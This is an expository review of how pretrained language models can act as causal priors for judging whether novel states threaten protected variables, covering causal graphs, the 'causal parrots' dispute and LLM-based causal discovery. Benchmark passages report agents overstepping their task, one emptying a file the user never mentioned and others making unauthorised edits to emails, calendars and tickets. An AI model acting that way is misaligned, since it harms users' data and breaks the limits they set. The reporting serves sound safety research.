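# Large pretrained models as a source of causal priors for judging novel states

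## Novel states, protected variables and the need for a causal prior

Large pretrained models are neural networks, most of them language models such as GPT and Claude, that developers train on large amounts of text before putting them to a particular use. Much of that text describes causes and effects, such as how a kink changes the flow in a pipe or what happens to a patient whose oxygen runs out. These models will answer causal questions about situations that nobody has measured, and some researchers now use the answers as causal priors, which are beliefs about what affects what, held before seeing any data on the situation.

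Such beliefs matter most to a system that acts in the world and meets a *novel state*, a situation that its training and testing did not cover. The system will also have *protected variables*, features of the world that it must not change or endanger, such as a patient's oxygen supply or computer files that the user never mentioned. It then needs a *relevance judgement* about whether the novel state could affect a given protected variable. There are no data yet on whether it could, but a pretrained model can supply a first guess, though researchers dispute how much anything can learn about causes from text alone, without intervening in the world.

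### Why unfamiliarity is a poor alarm

Novelty detectors, also called out-of-distribution detectors, score how different an input looks from the training data. The score doesn't measure the consequences of that difference, and many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that a delivery drone is less likely to crash if it fails to spot a distant bird of an unknown breed than if it fails to spot a nearby tree. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) proposes detectors that ignore new colours or lighting and react to changes that affect the robot's task, such as more densely packed obstacles.

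In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make the complaint precise by defining a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct. They argue that a safety monitor should reject any input outside that set, familiar or not. One of their image classifiers correctly labelled 93.7% of ordinary test photographs, and 80.4% after the brightness was doubled. A detector that rejected every brightened photograph would therefore reject mostly correct answers, and it would accept the 6.3% of ordinary photographs that the classifier got wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, still describes unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error.

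A small novelty can also matter a lot. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. By the end of training, the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Plaut and his collaborators then let the agent hand control to a mentor whenever a detector flagged a state as novel, but some established detectors did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut guesses that this is because moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than those detectors are usually used to detect.

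So a second judgement has to follow the alarm. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot monitor that works this way. A small language model turns each observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A fast routine flags an anomaly if the embedding is too far from the nearest one recorded in the robot's past trouble-free runs. A larger language model then reads a written description of the scene and chooses between carrying on and one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a different field. Meanwhile, the controller keeps the robot on a course from which every option is still open. The fast stage ran 20 times a second on the robot's own hardware, so most of the delay occurs on the rare occasions when something looks odd. The larger model judges whether the anomaly is relevant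 using only what it learned in training.

### One hose, two causal graphs

Suppose a hospital robot carrying linen down a corridor finds an unlabelled hose across its path, and its training included no hoses. The protected variable is the oxygen that reaches a patient's bedside. If the hose is an oxygen line, the robot's weight will squeeze it and reduce the flow to the patient. Driving over a vacuum cleaner hose can disrupt the cleaning but won't affect the patient's oxygen.

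A *causal graph* is a drawing of such a story, with a node for each variable and arrows between them. A *direct edge* is an arrow from one variable to another with no other listed variable between them. A *causal path* is a chain of direct edges, all pointing the same way, by which one variable can affect another. A *structural causal model* (SCM) underlies the graph. It has one equation for each variable, which specifies how the variable's causes and some random noise produce it.

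| | Oxygen line | Vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | wheel load → flow → bedside oxygen | wheel load → suction; no arrow leads on to bedside oxygen |
| SCM | flow = f(wheel load, noise); bedside oxygen = g(flow, noise) | suction = h(wheel load, noise); bedside oxygen = k(wall supply, noise) |
| Can wheel load change bedside oxygen? | Yes | No |

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*). Driving over the hose amounts to do(wheel load = 80 kg). In the left-hand model, the new value affects flow, which in turn affects bedside oxygen. In the right-hand model, it affects suction but nothing beyond that.

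The right-hand verdict needs no numbers. A lemma in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) implies that if no causal path runs from X to Y, setting X leaves Y unchanged in every model that fits the graph, whatever its equations. A path allows an effect but doesn't guarantee one. For example, a steel-reinforced oxygen hose might not compress at all under the wheels. "No path" is therefore the stronger claim, and the more dangerous one to get wrong, because it is only as reliable as the graph.

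The hose's colour shows why observing and intervening need separate notation. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one unlabelled hose in ten carries oxygen, that eight in ten oxygen hoses are green, and that one in ten of the others is green too. Seeing that a hose is green raises the chance that it carries oxygen from 10% to about 47%, but painting it green doesn't change that chance. The hose's purpose determines both its likely colour and which of the two graphs is true, and colour has no arrow to flow or to oxygen. A common cause like this can make two things correlate without either affecting the other. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) proves, under the usual assumptions, that a correlation in a causal graph requires either a causal path between the two variables, in one direction or the other, or a common cause. A robot that confuses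 evidence with cause might conclude that being grey makes a hose safe to drive over.

Most of what the robot needs here is old knowledge, for example that its wheels flatten soft things and that patients depend on piped oxygen. Clary (2023), in *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty*, similarly treats novelty as a replacement of some part of the familiar world's causal model, and argues that earlier observations can still settle some causal questions about the altered world. They do not settle the one that matters in the corridor, because the robot's records contain no hoses and so fit both graphs equally well. Plaut gives a related example of a coffee-making robot whose training never included a vase on the worktop, so its data are consistent with breaking one being good, bad or neutral. His robot is missing a value rather than the causal fact that the hospital robot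 is missing, but more of the same training data would help neither. Choosing between the hospital robot's two graphs therefore requires a prior.

### Naming, tracing and sizing

A question like "is this hose a problem?" bundles together three tasks that a model may do unequally well.

Someone or something first has to list the variables that matter. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) gives this task to pretrained models. The prompt contains a general description of the robot's surroundings, an image if the model can take one, and a request for a list of ways things could go wrong. Software then checks whether descriptions of new places resemble anything on the list. A variable missing from the list is never judged, and it is easy to leave one out. For example, *Providing newborn resuscitation at the mother's bedside* describes a mobile trolley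 whose hoses plug into the gas supply in the wall, and it reports that people can trip over them. Neither column of the table above has a variable for the nurse walking behind the robot. If staff safety were a protected variable, even the vacuum hose might need to be reassessed.

Tracing means deciding whether a causal path runs from the new thing to a protected variable. The path may have several links, and they may act slowly. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind comes in and knocks over a vase. Some safety schemes penalise an agent by comparing, at each step, what it does with what would happen if it did nothing from that moment on. Such a scheme penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts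 the door afterwards. At the next step the comparison starts with the door already open, so doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, and the scheme gives the agent no reason to go back and close the door.

Sizing means estimating how large the effect is. For the oxygen line, this depends on the function f, the weight of the robot, and how long a wheel rests on the hose. A yes-or-no measure doesn't capture size. Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty on irreversible actions treats breaking an egg and setting fire to the kitchen alike, since nobody can undo either. Still, if a system correctly judges that there is no causal path to the protected variable, sizing is unnecessary, and a system with no data on hoses is more likely to get the causal arrows right than the litres per minute.

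### Misses and false alarms

The two possible errors in a relevance judgement are a *miss*, where a protected variable is judged safe although the state can affect it, and a *false alarm*, where it is judged at risk although the state cannot affect it. Researchers score causal claims by *precision*, the share of claimed links that are real, and *recall*, the share of real links that are claimed. False alarms lower precision and misses lower recall.

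Suppose the robot meets 1,000 novel objects in a year, 20 of which could really disturb somebody's oxygen supply. A judge that flags 60 objects, 18 of them correctly, has a precision of 30% and a recall of 90%. It classifies 956 of the 1,000 objects correctly, while a judge that never flags anything classifies 980 correctly but is useless. Real dangers are usually rare, and when they are, accuracy favors a judge that flags nothing.

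The two errors also affect different people in different ways. After a false alarm the robot waits, a porter comes to look at the hose, and the linen is late. After a miss a patient is short of oxygen. Guérin and colleagues call the first a loss of availability and the second a loss of safety. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) plots the same trade-off for a robot that predicts collisions, with the share of time it can stay autonomous against the share of impending crashes it avoids. False alarms still do harm, because staff who have walked down the corridor forty times for nothing may well start waving the robot through.

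The relative severity of the two errors varies between protected variables. A scuffed wall can be repainted, but a few minutes without oxygen can cause permanent damage. When a system should stop and check depends on that balance and on how much effort checking takes.

### Side effects, delicate state and the designer's list

AI safety researchers came to this problem by studying side effects. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard case, in which a robot must carry a box across a room with a vase in the way. A reward for moving the box doesn't take the vase into account. Leike and colleagues argue that writing down every such constraint by hand is laborious and brittle, so they looked for a general rule against disturbing things. The rules available at the time measured how far the world had moved from the state it would otherwise have been in.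 Leike and colleagues concede that this distance probably depends on which variables one chooses to measure, so someone would still have to list what matters. Krakovna and colleagues connect the difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything that an action does *not* change.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones when the agent operates in the open world. They give three reasons why an agent may not know of these effects beforehand: the effects are hard to identify, the agent is deployed in a different environment from the one it was tested in, and users differ in what they mind. Their examples show that an agent's model sometimes lacks a variable and sometimes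 lacks a causal link. A self-driving car that drives fast through puddles and soaks pedestrians has no variable for whether pedestrians get wet. Self-driving cars in Boston that stopped in front of seagulls represented the birds as obstacles, but lacked the causal fact that edging forward makes them move, which engineers added later. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a hazard that emerged only after the product had reached homes in Asia. Any designer who thought of that hazard could have listed it, but lists of protected variables and their causes stay incomplete because designers learn of such hazards from incidents.

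Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a way to remove an agent's incentive to control parts of the world they call *delicate*, which are both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate action). Their example is a person's political beliefs, which a content-recommendation system might benefit from shifting. They train the agent only on the effects of its actions that do not run through the delicate part. They acknowledge that the delicate part must also be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom harm it, and that proving stability is an unsolved problem. Bedside oxygen is not stable in this sense. The linen robot has no incentive to cut the flow, but its wheels can still do so by accident. Protected variables therefore include both delicate ones and things a robot can break unintentionally, and preventing such accidents requires knowing the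 causal paths.

Present-day software agents run on pretrained models, so they already have some kind of causal prior, but it has not been enough to keep them from causing harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave leading agents 150 harmless-looking computing tasks and checked by program whether the agent finished each task and whether it caused a particular harm. In one task, the agent had to merge two files with a script that would not add the same text twice if run again. The agent did this by emptying the second file, which the user had not asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because a task was included only if some agent had already caused the harm on it. The results also don't show whether the agents failed to foresee the damage or foresaw it and went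 ahead.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers more ordinary office work, with 201 tasks in email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. The rate was about 21 to 22% where the item was linked to others, such as a recurring series of meetings or a ticket in another program, and 9 to 11% elsewhere. The published breakdown points to agents guessing which item the user meant when they should have asked, rather than failing to trace paths through linked records. About a fifth of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and in those any change made before asking the user counted as a violation. Simple arithmetic puts the rate without those tasks at roughly 7 to 9% for every kind of state, linked or not.

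## How causal knowledge gets into a text-trained model: the "causal parrots" dispute

A language model asked about the hospital robot's hose has no experience of driving over one. In pretraining it learned only to predict the next word of human-written text, and a theorem about causal inference appears to rule out learning about causes this way. The "causal parrots" dispute is about whether the theorem does rule this out. It takes its name from a 2023 paper arguing that language models recite causal facts without understanding them.

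### What observation leaves open

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, sorts questions about a system into three layers: what seeing one thing tells us about another, what would happen if somebody intervened, and what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical drug for which the first two layers give different answers. The survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take the drug than among those who don't, but only 25% would survive if everybody took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients whom it helps, so the observed difference reflects their choice of patients as well as the drug's effect.

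Their causal hierarchy theorem generalises the example. For almost every SCM, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but different results under intervention. (Exceptions exist, but a randomly drawn SCM has zero probability of being one.) For instance, X and Y might always be equal, with each being 1 half the time. Either X is a coin flip and Y copies it, or Y is the coin flip and X copies it. A million observations would fit both models equally well, but do(X = 1) makes Y equal to 1 in the first model and leaves it a coin flip in the second.

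Extra assumptions can make it possible to infer causes from observations alone. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) mention that observations determine the causal graph if there are no hidden common causes, all effects are linear and the noise doesn't follow a bell curve. They also prove that assumptions strong enough to support causal conclusions in general cannot themselves be verified statistically. Knowing which variable comes first in time isn't enough to get around the theorem. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright sums up the need for causal assumptions as "no causes in, no causes out". If a language model has correct causal beliefs, then, some causal information must have gone into it.

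### Causal facts as data

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) points out what it calls a loophole. The theorem applies to someone who has observations of a system but no causal assumptions about it, whereas text can contain causal assumptions as part of the data. For example, a researcher could work out that altitude affects temperature from measurements on many mountains, given suitable assumptions about the noise. A model trained on Wikipedia can learn this from a sentence that states it, without analysing any measurements. It will learn false causal statements from other texts in the same way, which is why, on this account, language models answer some causal questions correctly and others wrongly.

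Zečević and colleagues formalize this idea by defining a *meta SCM*. Let M₁ be the SCM of the system being studied. Another SCM, M₂, is meta with respect to M₁ if observing M₂ is enough to answer questions about interventions in M₁. For example, M₂ could be the process that produces encyclopaedias, with statements about what causes what as its variables.

They illustrate this with a correlation of 0.79, published in 2012, between the chocolate that a country eats per head and its number of Nobel laureates. An SCM in which chocolate produces laureates fits those data reasonably well, but it is more plausible that national wealth raises both. In a simplified yes-or-no version, X = 1 means high chocolate consumption, Y = 1 means many laureates and Z = 1 means a rich country:

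- X = Z and E₁
- Y = Z and E₂

Here Z, E₁ and E₂ are independent fair coin flips, so a country eats a lot of chocolate only if it is rich and a second coin lands heads. The chance of many laureates is P(Y = 1) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate it is 1/2, because they are all rich. Forcing every country to eat a lot of chocolate doesn't change the equation for Y, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/4.

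The chocolate and Nobel figures alone are not enough to tell whether the answer is 1/2 or 1/4. The example's meta SCM has a single variable, W, whose value is the graph X ← Z → Y, stored as a table of 0s and 1s. A single observation of W shows that no arrow leaves X, so making people eat chocolate does not affect the number of laureates, and the answer is 1/4.

The number comes from ordinary statistics on how many countries have many laureates, not from W. W supplies only the claim that the intervention changes nothing, but a relevance judgement needs that claim, and observation couldn't supply it. The example works only because W is correct, and text in general isn't guaranteed to be.

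### The conjecture and its experiments

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and stating that fact minimised its training error. They call this the *correlation of causal facts*, since the question whether altitude affects temperature and the statement that it does tend to appear together in text.

Proving the conjecture would require identifying the meta SCM that generated the causal facts in the training data, showing that these facts are the best answers under the model's training objective, and showing that models do give them as answers. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps infeasible, or at least "fiendishly difficult", to validate, so they tested only the last. This test is weak because a model that worked out the right answer itself would also pass. The conjecture also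 allows models to be wrong much of the time, so wrong answers don't count against it.

The experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They first tested GPT-3, Luminous (from the German company Aleph Alpha) and Meta's OPT, and a later version of the paper added GPT-4. One set contained 36 questions on intuitive physics, such as what we can infer about a table when a ball rolls off it. GPT-4 answered 92% correctly, GPT-3 61%, OPT 19% and Luminous 11%.

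Another set had 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" The chains had up to ten variables and were sometimes given in shuffled order. GPT-3 scored 45%, Luminous 50%, OPT 20% and GPT-4 100%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-3 to 100%, OPT to 80% and Luminous to 75%. But with some of these prompts, Luminous and OPT gave the same answer to every question, and always answering yes would have scored 75%.

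Zečević and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had seen the questions, because an earlier version of their paper was online when OpenAI trained the model and they had sent OpenAI the questions when testing GPT-3. They could not prove that GPT-4 had seen them, and they did not test whether it had memorised the questions and could reproduce them from fragments.

Leaked questions are a less convincing explanation for the results on another 15 questions, some of which used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Zečević and colleagues don't list these among the questions that may have leaked. GPT-4 got all six of the causal chains with invented words right without worked examples, while GPT-3 got none. No text in the training data can have stated what a Quab causes, so GPT-4 must have combined the statements in its prompt. This doesn't show that it can do the same with *parametric knowledge*,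 which comes from training rather than from the prompt.

Finally, the researchers asked the models to reconstruct six published causal graphs, the *reference graphs*, and scored the answers against them. They asked about every pair of variables in both directions and in five wordings. GPT-4 has no score for the last graph, about a burglar alarm, because it replied that it knew nothing about the John and Mary who might phone when the alarm sounds. For the other graphs, the table gives averages over the five wordings. Edge errors are the arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to match the reference graph. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

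| Reference graph | Edge errors, GPT-3 | Edge errors, GPT-4 | F1, GPT-3 | F1, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Health | 4.0 | 6.2 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Driving | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Recovery | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Cancer | 7.0 | 7.4 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Zečević and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was "as bad" here as its predecessor, GPT-3. That is fair if we count edge errors, since GPT-4 did better only on the driving graph, but GPT-4 had the higher F1 score on all five graphs. The two measures disagree because edge-error counts treat a missing arrow and a false one as equally bad, which favors GPT-3 because it claimed few arrows and the reference graphs contain few.

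GPT-3 and GPT-4 both score 0.8 on the altitude graph, which has a single arrow from altitude to temperature, but the equal scores hide different errors. The published averages imply that GPT-3 found the arrow under one wording and claimed no arrow under the other four. GPT-4 gave the correct graph once, drew arrows in both directions three times, and drew nothing once. Each model was therefore off by one edge in four of the five wordings, which explains the 0.8, but GPT-3 missed the effect of altitude on temperature four times and GPT-4 missed it once. If temperature were a protected variable, GPT-4 would have been much the safer judge, although it would also have raised false alarms by claiming that temperature affects altitude.

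### Whether recitation is enough

Even if the conjecture is right, a recited fact can be correct, and someone can act on it. A porter who has read in a manual that a crushed oxygen line endangers a patient will keep trolleys off it without ever having crushed one. Zečević and colleagues grant this. They call a model causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right fact about interventions, wherever the fact came from. They object that models *know* some causal facts without *understanding* them, but they still recommend using language models as a head start for learning and inference, which is close to what a causal prior is for.

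A reciter should fail, however, where no text states the fact. Zečević and colleagues in effect built a pure reciter. They took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge, and wrote each pair as sentences in both the right and the reversed direction. To decide whether an arrow belonged in a graph, a program found the stored sentence most similar to the claim and copied its label. This worked perfectly for smoking and cancer, which ConceptNet lists in those words. For the effect of driving style on remaining fuel, it was right under four wordings, but under the fifth the closest match was a reversed sentence in which lack of fuel causes driving. On the health and burglar alarm graphs, for which the researchers could not confirm that ConceptNet held related facts, the program made 6.8 and 11.4 edge errors, compared with 4.0 and 4.6 when they asked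 GPT-3 directly.

A lot therefore depends on what counts as stated. Probably no text mentions both a linen robot's wheels and this particular patient, but many texts state the general facts that connect the two. If the conjecture requires the whole fact to have appeared in training, language models would be nearly useless for novel states. GPT-4's success with invented words already fits poorly with that strict reading. A looser reading allows a model to combine separate facts it has read, but then "recitation" includes much of what people call reasoning.

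The stated facts also have to agree with one another. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) describes DEMOCRITUS, a system that prompts a language model for topics, causal questions and causal statements in many fields, then tries to combine the statements into one large causal model. The main technical difficulty is making the result coherent, because the raw statements are fragmented and may be ambiguous or conflict with each other.

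*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) goes further than Zečević and colleagues. It argues that a causal discovery algorithm should not use a language model's causal judgements as a *hard constraint*, which data cannot overrule, or even as a *soft prior*, which data can overrule. This would make sense if the judgements did more harm than good on average. Finding out whether they do requires measuring how often they are right, because the hierarchy theorem cannot establish it.

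### Reading about other people's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) question the parrots argument's premise that text is observational data. A language model learns passively, without choosing or carrying out interventions, but much of its training text describes interventions by people, for example in scientific articles or a programmer's account of fixing a bug. The experimental results reported in such text are still interventional data, even though the model didn't run the experiments.

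They then tested whether a passive learner could pick up a general method for discovering causes. Each round of their main experiment had five variables, A to E, connected by a new random causal graph. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed what changed, and then chose the best intervention for raising a particular variable. A neural network learned to imitate recordings of the expert. None of the graphs in those recordings contained a causal path from D to E, but in the test graphs E depended most strongly on a path through D. When the network was allowed to act, it found this link through its own interventions and used it to earn nearly the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had worked best so far.

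A further test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-word prediction. The model had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these features. Chinchilla could solve the task when the third feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

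These results count against the claim that passive training can teach nothing general about causation. However, the graphs were small and had no loops, and Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. The results are less useful for the hospital robot, because the network had learned a method of experimenting and still had to intervene at test time. The robot's most direct experiment would be to drive over the hose and see whether the patient's oxygen falls, which is the accident it is supposed to prevent. It could instead follow the hose to its socket in the wall, but it would already need some causal knowledge to tell that this option is harmless.

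### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask what an agent must know if it copes well with change. They consider an agent that makes one decision and gets a score, or *utility*, that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The world can change through local interventions, which alter one variable without regard to the others, and through random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. They prove that if the agent's regret stays below a fixed bound under every such change, one can recover an approximate causal model of its world from its decisions alone. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it, and when regret is zero, the model is exact.

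The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a doctor labels patients as high-risk or low-risk, and is told that each has received a new treatment with probability q. She chooses "high" when q is below 0.25 and "low" when it is above. At the switching point, q = 0.25, the two labels must be equally good, so "low" must be three times as advantageous for a treated patient as "high" is for an untreated one (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1). We can therefore infer something about what the treatment does from her labels. Richens and Everitt show that enough switching points, over changes to all the variables, determine the causal graph and its probabilities in almost all cases.

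The theorem assumes an agent whose regret is bounded under *all* local interventions. Nobody has shown this of a language model, so coping with many unfamiliar situations doesn't prove that a language model contains a causal model. Whether language models judge unfamiliar changes well is itself disputed. Richens and Everitt note that training cannot produce a causal model if the training data don't determine one, and they say it is debated whether language models that do well on causal benchmarks are really reasoning about causes. The theorem also partly supports the sceptics, because it implies that a language model without a causal model of some system will decide badly after some change to that system.

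The theorem's other conditions also fit the hospital corridor poorly. It assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the world that determines its score. This holds when a doctor labels a patient, but the robot's wheels do affect the hose. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this assumption. They also treat the list of variables as fixed. The arrival of an unknown hose could be described as adding a variable, which is not naturally a local intervention. The recovered model also covers only variables that affect the agent's utility. If the robot's score depends only on delivering linen, the robot could be perfectly robust by that standard and have learned nothing about what affects a patient's oxygen.

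A later theorem drops the first of these conditions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act on their surroundings and pursue goals made of up to n steps. Let δ be the largest share by which the agent's chance of success falls short of an ideal agent's, and let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. One can then recover an estimate of P from the agent's behaviour with an error of at most

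√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Agents with longer goals therefore need a more accurate model, while no model can be recovered from agents that are optimal only for immediate outcomes. The theorem is limited for rare harms and permanent harms, which a system with protected variables most needs to model. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 for an outcome that occurs half the time and about 0.02 for one that occurs 1% of the time, so an agent could be that competent and still treat the rare outcome as impossible. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it does not cover permanent harm.

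*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do when they generate text. The world model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate. The extension also covers agents with a narrower range of abilities, but it still assumes that the agent has demonstrated competence.

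### People as the standard of comparison

Some of the newer evidence for the parrots view consists of mistakes that a reasoner who understood causes supposedly wouldn't make. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave language models 1,000 medical scenarios with too little information to establish that one thing caused another. Every model tested tended to infer a cause anyway, and the paper presents this as support for the view that models reproduce causal language without comprehension. But psychologists devised this kind of task because people make the same mistake, known as the illusion of causality. The result is a good reason to distrust a model's reading of weak medical evidence, but it is weak evidence that models lack a comprehension of causes that people have.

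*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on questions about everyday causes. In one scenario, soup is on a stove and somebody turns the stove on. Nearly everyone correctly judges that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, the stove doesn't affect it and the soup is more likely to get colder, but people and models both do badly on this version, an error called a false alarm here. Across similar items, people were right 92% of the time when a change of state would follow and 79% of the time when a small edit to the wording meant that it wouldn't.

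Overall, people averaged 71%, against 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. Studdiford and Lupyan also found artificial neurons inside language models that respond to the specific content of a scenario and others that respond to its abstract structure. When they disturbed both kinds, they found that the content-sensitive neurons were mainly responsible for the models' resemblance to human answers. They conclude that everyday causal reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in people as well as in models. If so, matching patterns doesn't disqualify a model as a source of causal beliefs, since we accept such beliefs from people who do the same. But the neuron experiments explain why models resemble people, and the two most accurate models resembled people less, so how those models reached their correct answers remains an open question.

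## Getting from a model's answers to a verdict on what could be affected

We learn a language model's causal beliefs by asking it questions, and the form of the questions affects which mistakes end up in the verdict. Most researchers want a complete causal graph, so they give the model a list of variables, usually with a short description of each but no measurements, and ask about the arrows between them. A relevance judgement depends only on whether a causal path reaches the protected variable, so an answer that makes the graph wrong can still be good enough for that judgement.

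### Asking about pairs

The simplest procedure, which Zečević and colleagues used, is to ask the model whether the first variable in each ordered pair causes the second. The output is a yes or no for each possible arrow in the causal graph. A list of n variables has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so 186 variables need 34,410 questions.

Asking about each pair of variables only once, with three possible answers, halves the number of questions. In *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues (2024) let the model answer that changing A changes B, that changing B changes A, or that there is no causal relationship. They still found this impractical for a graph of nerve injuries and pain symptoms with 221 variables, which would have taken 24,310 questions. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) describes a method that queries the model selectively and needed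 237 questions across its benchmarks, where asking about every pair would have taken 1,483.

The wording of the "no" option matters too. *Causal Structure Learning Supervised by Large Language Model* (Ban, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar question, but the third option is that changes in the two variables "are not correlated", and the fourth is "uncertain". For correlated variables that don't affect each other, such as the hose's colour and the patient's oxygen, none of the first three options is true, and a model that tends not to answer "uncertain" may wrongly choose a causal option.

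Models may also favour an option because of its place in the list. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors* (Lyu, Turcan and colleagues, 2025) counters this by repeating each question five times, shuffling the answer options, and keeping an arrow only if the majority agrees under both orders. The method first uses data to decide which variables are linked, so an inconsistent answer leaves a link of unknown direction. A robot with no data on hoses would have no link at all, and if it threw out every inconsistent answer, it could miss a real danger.

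Even correct answers about pairs of variables can lead to a wrong causal graph. Suppose A affects B and B affects C. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Causal Discovery and Large Language Models*, point out that "A causes C" may be an acceptable answer about that pair, but a direct edge from A to C would be wrong. The edge would be correct if B were not among the graph's variables.

*Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) counts the errors this produces. A variable's *children* are the variables it has a direct edge to, and its *descendants* are all the variables it can reach by a causal path. A perfect expert who sees only one pair at a time will draw an arrow from each variable to every descendant, so the number of wrong arrows is the sum, over all variables, of descendants minus children. For the oxygen hose the sum is 1, because the expert also draws an arrow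 straight from wheel load to bedside oxygen. A published graph about growing malting barley has 84 direct edges and 539 pairs joined by a path, so the expert would draw 455 wrong arrows. Each of these would still correctly show that a path exists, so they would not harm a relevance judgement.

### Working outwards, or asking for everything at once

Jiralerspong and colleagues cut the number of questions with a procedure now known as LLM-BFS, after breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph.

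1. The model receives descriptions of all the variables and names those that no other variable affects. These form a queue.
2. A program takes the first variable in the queue, shows the model the arrows found so far, and asks which variables this one causes.
3. The program draws an arrow to each variable named, unless the arrow would complete a loop. It adds any variable that hasn't yet been in the queue to the end.
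4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the queue is empty.

Each variable gets at most one turn, so 186 variables need at most 187 questions. GPT-4 also claimed fewer arrows this way. On Asia, a well-known graph of lung disease with eight variables and eight edges, it claimed 7 arrows, compared with 20 when Jiralerspong and colleagues asked about pairs. On Child, a graph of heart disease in newborns with 20 variables and 25 edges, it claimed 27 arrows, compared with 61 for pairs. Indirect effects may explain some of the extra arrows, but not all of them. Thirteen of the 20 pairwise arrows on Asia were wrong, and only ten pairs in that graph are linked indirectly, so at least three arrows were wrong even as claims about indirect effects.

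LLM-BFS can miss a danger without anyone noticing. If the model doesn't list wheel load as unaffected by other variables, and never names it as an effect of one, wheel load never enters the queue, so no arrow can leave it and it looks harmless. The loop check also keeps whichever conflicting arrow comes first, so an early false arrow from flow to wheel load would block the true arrow in the other direction. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) also objects that many of the model's answers still concern uninformative pairs. A relevance judgement could avoid much of this by starting the queue with wheel load alone and stopping when bedside oxygen is reached, which takes two questions if the model answers both correctly.

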